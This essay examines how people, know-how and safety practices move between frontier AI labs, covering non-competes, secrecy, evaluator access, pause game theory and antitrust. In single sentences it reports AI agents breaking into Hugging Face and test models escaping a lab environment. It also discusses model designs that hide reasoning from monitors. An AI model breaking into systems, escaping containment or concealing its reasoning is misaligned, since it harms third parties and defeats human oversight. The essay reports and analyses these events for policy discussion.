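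Patent citations are a poor guide to how know-how spreads between frontier labs, because the labs keep many of their training methods secret and don't patent what they learn from failures. *AI Spillover is Different* measures productivity instead, using more than 460 million job records and over 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. It estimates how much a company's output depends on its own capital and staff, and how much on the AI investments of the companies it hires AI workers from. After accounting for the size of the workforce, the gain from other companies' AI investments was two to three times the equivalent gain for ordinary information technology. The paper cites an earlier study by Tambe and Hitt, which found that hiring experienced IT workers brought a company 20% to 30% of the return that the workers' previous employers got from their own IT investments.

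Companies benefited from hiring people from firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, but got little from hiring elsewhere. The likely reason is that people at such firms do many kinds of work and so have more to pass on. Frontier labs are arguably firms of this kind, but most of the companies in the data were using AI to run some other business. The result could also arise because successful companies find it easier to hire from such firms. To guard against this, the study used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect hiring for reasons unrelated to any one company's success.

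### Whether free movement makes an industry more inventive

Michigan refused to enforce non-competes from 1905 until 1985, when it repealed its ban on them, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. This gave economists an unusually clean test of what non-competes do. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors' job changes in Michigan and in other states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became 8.1% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The drop was about 16% for those who specialised in a narrow field.

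The legislature seems not to have intended the change, so employers probably hadn't lobbied for it in response to a wave of departures. The larger effect on specialists suggests that California's refusal to enforce non-competes matters a lot to people who train large language models, since few employers outside the AI labs can use all they know. But the study measured moves and didn't test whether Michigan's companies became less inventive.

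The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts enforced them. Each employer wants to keep its own staff while hiring freely from everyone else, so if the law allows non-competes, each will use them and know-how will stop moving between firms. A ban takes that choice away from all employers, and Gilson thought the industry as a whole gained more from shared know-how than each firm lost.

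Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the average for such workers. The rate was also high in California's other computer clusters, which is consistent with state law being a cause. But there was no such difference outside the computer industry, even though the same law applies to every industry, so something about computer companies must have mattered too.

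Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman's *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020) attributes much of Route 128's decline to its dependence on minicomputers, which personal computers replaced, and points out that Californian employers have other ways of keeping staff, such as shares that vest slowly. Free movement can also discourage employers from investing in training, since the people they train may leave for a competitor. Evan Starr found that workers in states with average enforcement of non-competes got about 14% more training than they would have with no enforcement.

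That effect is hard to see in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have spent enormous sums in a state where any of their researchers can leave for a rival at any time. They might have spent even more on research if it were better protected, but the industry hasn't been short of investment.

### The comparison with Chinese labs

China's leading labs offer some evidence that hiring from the leaders isn't the main way to catch up, since they recruit few people from those labs and are not far behind. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution, including universities. There are important exceptions, such as Wu Yonghui, who left Google to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who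 went from OpenAI to Tencent. But such moves are far less common than moves between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Chinese labs are nevertheless close behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models take four months to match the best closed one, and most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. A lab evidently doesn't need a steady supply of American recruits to stay within a few months of the leaders.

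This doesn't show that recruits are useless. Chinese labs could read American papers, use American products and distil their answers, and many of their researchers had colleagues or former classmates in the United States. With more recruits, they might have been two months behind instead of four. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so part of the four-month gap may come from a shortage of computing power, which would make the gap in know-how smaller than four months.

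The estimate also compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and a model can match a rival's test scores without being as useful. Most importantly, following is easier than leading, because a lab that sees o1 already knows that reasoning models work, which the lab that built it had to find out. Experienced people probably help most when a lab is trying something nobody has shown to be possible, and the Chinese comparison provides little evidence about their value in that situation.

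### Publishing less and telling fewer people

The simplest defence is to publish late. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some generative AI papers is longer than the four months that open models take to catch up, so rivals may reach the same result by other means before such a paper comes out. The delay also deprives the researchers of credit for being first, which may have hurt DeepMind's recruiting.

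Stricter review can also suppress unwelcome findings. According to the *Financial Times* report on the embargo, a DeepMind employee said the company had stopped research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

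Labs also limit what their own staff know. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic shares its most valuable training methods only with people who need them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had let only approved staff discuss o1 while it was in development, and had tightened its security further after DeepSeek's success. Researchers can't take a method to a competitor if they never heard of it, but a lab that shares too little internally may repeat its own failed experiments.

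### Agreements not to criticise

A lab could hardly operate without confidentiality agreements, which protect information. Non-disparagement agreements bar people from criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing secret.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

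Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. The threat may still have kept some people quiet while the terms were in force, but nobody knows how many.

### The dismissals of October 2026

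On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. People can read these steps to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. By the summer of 2026, staff at several labs were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni wanted the labs to agree not to build models that humans couldn't monitor. This was awkward because he needed to discuss a class of designs with people outside the company, and a model's design is one of a lab's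 most valuable secrets.

Korbak also worked with outsiders. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal against less readable designs.

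According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI started a leak investigation after The Information claimed on 1 September that the company's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff suspected the three of passing information to Greenblatt and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

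OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

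The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while Korbak was working on it. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against her unclear.

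Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Some evidence counts against a general purge of critics. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition asking for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI didn't dismiss them. Other people whom security staff questioned in the leak investigation also seem to have kept their jobs. But the three were unusually active, and OpenAI could have tolerated the petition and still fired them for bringing in outsiders.

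The two explanations may overlap. Someone who thinks a danger is urgent will be tempted to talk to outside experts before the company has settled the rules, and a security team may see that as a breach whatever the motive. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it had told the researchers in writing what they had mishandled, which they say it never did. Privacy and legal advice can explain keeping the details from the public, but not from the people it dismissed.

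In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says he shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers after checking it for anything sensitive. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and suspects that this is why it has said less this time.

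Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such organisations. Clear rules should help OpenAI too, since they make real breaches easier to identify. Since January 2026, California law has protected some safety staff at frontier labs if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act. It doesn't extend that protection to reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR.

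### How much outsiders get to see

Labs have a serious argument for secrecy even where safety is concerned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that removing the evidence made this conclusion harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

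McCandlish also said the information was commercially sensitive, and the published report doesn't show which reason explains each cut. But METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended on evidence it couldn't publish, and it listed the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore know when they are relying on METR's judgment, which is better than having to rely on Anthropic's.

In October Anthropic began a broader arrangement, described in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, and METR can publish without approval apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The permitted redactions include certain details of model architecture, and Anthropic has told its staff not to share architectures with METR because it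 thinks the risk of a leak is high. But architecture is what Balesni and Korbak were worried about, since it can determine whether anyone can monitor a model. An evaluator may be able to judge this without the full design by testing how much of a model's reasoning appears in writing, provided the lab allows those tests on unreleased models.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher said none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to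 speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company shouldn't choose whom its investigators may interview. That objection is stronger than the one about redactions, because a restricted list of interviews can keep the evaluators themselves from learning that a problem exists, while a redaction hides known evidence from the public.

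Evaluators could also become a new way for know-how to spread between labs. METR now works inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so its staff may learn sensitive information about both companies. Evaluators also change jobs. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and METR has since hired Greenblatt. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually keeps someone who has seen confidential material out of certain jobs for a while, much as garden leave does for a departing researcher.

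## Whether personal ties help labs coordinate on safety

A lab can let evaluators in on its own, but slowing down alone is harder because the lab will fall behind rivals that don't slow down. Many of the people who would have to agree on a slowdown used to be colleagues, and people disagree about whether that helps.

Personal ties might help labs coordinate on safety, because former colleagues may trust each other, use the same vocabulary and agree on restraint more easily than strangers. If so, labs with many people in common, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would cooperate earlier and more closely than other labs, and safety practices would spread when the people who know them change jobs. But personal ties might also make coordination harder. Founders who left in anger may trust their old employer less than a stranger would, and constant recruiting may make labs wary of letting their researchers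 meet. In that case, OpenAI and Anthropic would cooperate less than other pairs of labs.

A simpler explanation is that labs cooperate when an incident frightens all of them or when governments and the public pressure them. If so, cooperation should follow such events and include labs with few people in common.

### When trust would matter

Suppose a lab values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both pause, and at 4 if both race. It gets 7 if it races while its rival pauses, and 0 if it pauses while its rival races. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 4 + 3*p*. Pausing is better once *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. An old friendship could raise *p* from 40% to 70% and so change the lab's decision from racing to pausing.

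If racing while its rival pauses is worth 12 to a lab instead of 7, the lab does better by racing however much it trusts its rival. Even if it is certain the rival will pause, it gets 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison made in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trust can't solve it, so the labs need a rule with penalties.

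Trust is harder to rely on when there are more labs. Suppose a lab has four rivals and any one of them can spoil the pause. In the version with 7, each rival then has to be about 87% likely to pause, assuming they decide independently. Good relations between Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough if both distrusted Meta.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes a similar model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two sides may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader may pause while the other side races to catch up. Personal trust would help mainly when both sides want to pause. The article applies the model to the United States and China, whose AI developers share few former colleagues.

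According to the same article, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Staff who change labs could make cheating harder to hide, since they know whether their old employer was keeping its promises. But confidentiality agreements limit what they can say, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing more about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous.

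### Safety researchers and the spread of thresholds

Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human judgements, as did Dario Amodei and Tom Brown. He later moved to OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic two weeks later. John Schulman also left OpenAI for Anthropic that August. He wanted to concentrate on alignment, making AI systems do what people intend, but said OpenAI's leaders had supported that research. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic in January 2026, reportedly to work under Leike.

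These moves concentrated safety researchers at Anthropic more than they spread them across labs. Some people have moved the other way, including Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its work on preparing for severe risks.

Capability thresholds are a good test of whether people take safety practices with them when they change labs. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a lab promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before Leike joined Anthropic. The best-known safety researchers were moving to Anthropic, so they can't have carried the idea from there to the other labs.

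Meta and xAI published their own safety policies in early 2025, after promising governments at a summit in Seoul that they would. Imitation and public pressure seem to explain this better than personal ties do. Such ties may have mattered earlier, because METR helped develop the idea of these policies and its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI.

These policies were also easy to copy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes such commitments as often vague and thinly justified, but defends this as a way to start early and improve with practice. Still, a lab can copy the format of a rival's policy without adopting the habits that make it work, and those habits may depend more on experienced people than the format does.

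Amodei (2026) thinks competition for recruits spreads safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". If he is right, competing for recruits can make labs more careful even when they don't trust each other, a benefit the gloomier view leaves out.

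However, he names no practice that spread this way, and his account makes his own company look good. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

### The exchange of safety tests in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and agreed to relax some of the usual safeguards for the tests. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

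This is the best evidence that personal ties help labs coordinate on safety. The two labs with the strongest personal connections worked together in a way that neither is known to have done with Google or Meta at the time. No single incident had forced them to, and they published results that embarrassed both companies. But both were leading developers with large safety teams that already ran similar tests, so they might have worked together even without a shared past.

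The labs also gave up little in the exchange, since neither revealed its training methods or delayed a model. Around the same time, Anthropic accused another OpenAI team of breaking its terms of service and cut off that team's access to Claude. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two matters were unrelated and that he expected competition to stay fierce. The labs could evidently cooperate on safety tests while they were in conflict over their products.

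### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day it had 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

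Old connections probably helped the letter circulate. Axios describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" whose companies hire from the same small pool. But many of those connections already existed in June 2024, when South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* covered an earlier letter that only 13 current and former employees signed.

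The main change was in what the models could do. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that two test models had escaped a lab environment. Signing was also safer in 2026, because the 2024 letter criticised the signers' employers, while two of the largest employers endorsed the new one. The signers promised nothing, so the 2026 letter is weak evidence that they would accept a slowdown that cost them money.

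Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Soon afterwards, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. This sympathy between the labs' staff did not stop their employers from competing for the contract. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were meanwhile said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

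The labs also disagreed about open models. Days before the pacing letter, companies had published a letter in favour of models anyone can download. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it and instead published its own position, which called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Despite their shared origins, Anthropic and its rivals did not agree on a common policy where their business interests or views of the danger differed.

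### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each lab would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

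Altman agreed the same day that the labs needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the plan within hours.

Friendship is a poor explanation for this. Altman and Musk had faced each other in court that spring, and in February Altman had called an Anthropic advert "clearly dishonest", yet these men still agreed. Amodei said he wrote because of AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The timing suggests that shared alarm brought the labs together.

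Public agreement required very little, though. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. thezvi argues that the promise of employee-like access has been only partly kept, because even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to protect. Long acquaintance doesn't remove that problem, and may make it worse if former colleagues know which details to look for.

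The clearest sacrifice since then was Anthropic's own decision to delay pretraining of its next model. Amodei wrote that the delay was "at least six weeks" and was meant to improve security and alignment. His post is reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which attacks his motives. Other labs don't appear to have promised an equivalent delay in return.

### Why rivals may not simply agree

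Labs that agreed to slow down could violate the Sherman Act's ban on unreasonable restraints of trade, even if they trusted each other completely. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and plain limits on output, as automatically illegal.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a plain limit on output, in which case even a good safety reason probably wouldn't make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully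 Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

Labs would also take a legal risk if they agreed not to recruit each other's staff. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over no-poach agreements, in which pairs of companies had promised not to cold-call each other's staff. The companies settled at once, paid no fine and promised not to make such agreements for five years.

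About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million, which Judge Lucy Koh rejected as too low. In 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million, or about $6,500 per employee before legal fees. The other defendants had already settled for $20 million.

The evidence in that case included emails between people who knew each other well. In 2007 Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and a member of Apple's board, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google fired the recruiter, and Jobs replied with a smiley face. Personal ties helped these rivals cooperate at their employees' expense. This gives officials one reason to be suspicious when the heads of AI labs ask for permission to make agreements.

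Since 2016 the Justice Department has warned that no-poach agreements can be crimes, although it has lost most of its no-poach trials. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't lawfully agree to stop hiring each other's researchers just because the departures damage trust. Either could decide on its own to recruit less aggressively. A promise not to recruit people working on a joint safety project while the project lasts might be lawful if the project needed it. A general no-poach agreement would also remove the pressure that Amodei says spreads good safety practices.

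### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei suggested that coordination might need government mediation or waivers of antitrust law. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, while it was still under negotiation. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the need for an exemption as an open question.

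The "moat-digging" charge comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, who said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse.

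Other officials were more open to cooperation, but not to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said the law doesn't forbid legitimate safety work, so companies don't need an exemption for it.

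Kanter is probably right about sharing test results or warnings of attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their tests in 2025 without an exemption, and the government had already said in 2014 that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or release dates, which is what Amodei wants to discuss.

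Guidance also offers limited protection, because it describes what federal officials intend to do, but state authorities and private plaintiffs can still sue. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that even the fear of an antitrust case can discourage cautious companies from cooperating on safety. It suggests that Congress could protect this cooperation by law, as it did for sharing information about cyberattacks.

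A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid much of the problem. If Congress set the same limit for every lab, the labs could obey it without agreeing among themselves. They can already lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, but objects that the rules would burden new companies more than established ones. That is a real drawback, though lawmakers could reduce it by applying the rules only to the largest training runs.

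### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed the inquiry, which began before the attack on Hugging Face. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information.

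The FTC is pursuing a consumer-protection case, not accusing the labs of forming a cartel, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) makes clear. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also reportedly plans to question top executives and send demands to other companies later. Those were the latest public steps reported in October, and the FTC had not announced any findings.

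The investigation could still make labs less willing to write frankly to METR if the FTC can demand the correspondence. But the threat of an investigation also gives labs a reason to let evaluators find problems early.

### Evaluators and officials who came from the labs

Governments and evaluators hire former lab staff because few other people have seen a frontier model being trained. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British equivalent. People with this experience know which questions to ask and are harder to mislead. Labs may also be more willing to give them access.

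An evaluator who used to work at a lab may have friends there, hope to work there again or still own its shares. Someone who left Anthropic with 100,000 shares would have had $8.3 million in stock at the listing price. If they wrote a critical report that caused the share price to fall 10%, it would cost them $830,000. US federal officials can't take part in matters that affect their own shares, and they normally have to stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year. No general law like this covers private evaluators, who rely on contracts and their own policies.

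Some critics see a conflict of interest at METR. The American Conservative alleges that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture has a much larger financial reason than METR to please Anthropic, though it has fewer personal ties to the company.

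Family and funding links don't show that METR has softened a finding, and its conclusions about Anthropic's speed were unflattering. However, outsiders can't easily tell when an evaluator has chosen not to ask a question. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and bank supervision has had the same problem. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings in which colleagues supervising Goldman Sachs seemed reluctant to challenge the bank.

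If a government agency chose and paid the evaluators, they would have less reason to please the labs. But many would probably still be former colleagues of the people they were checking, at least until more people outside the labs learn how frontier models are trained.
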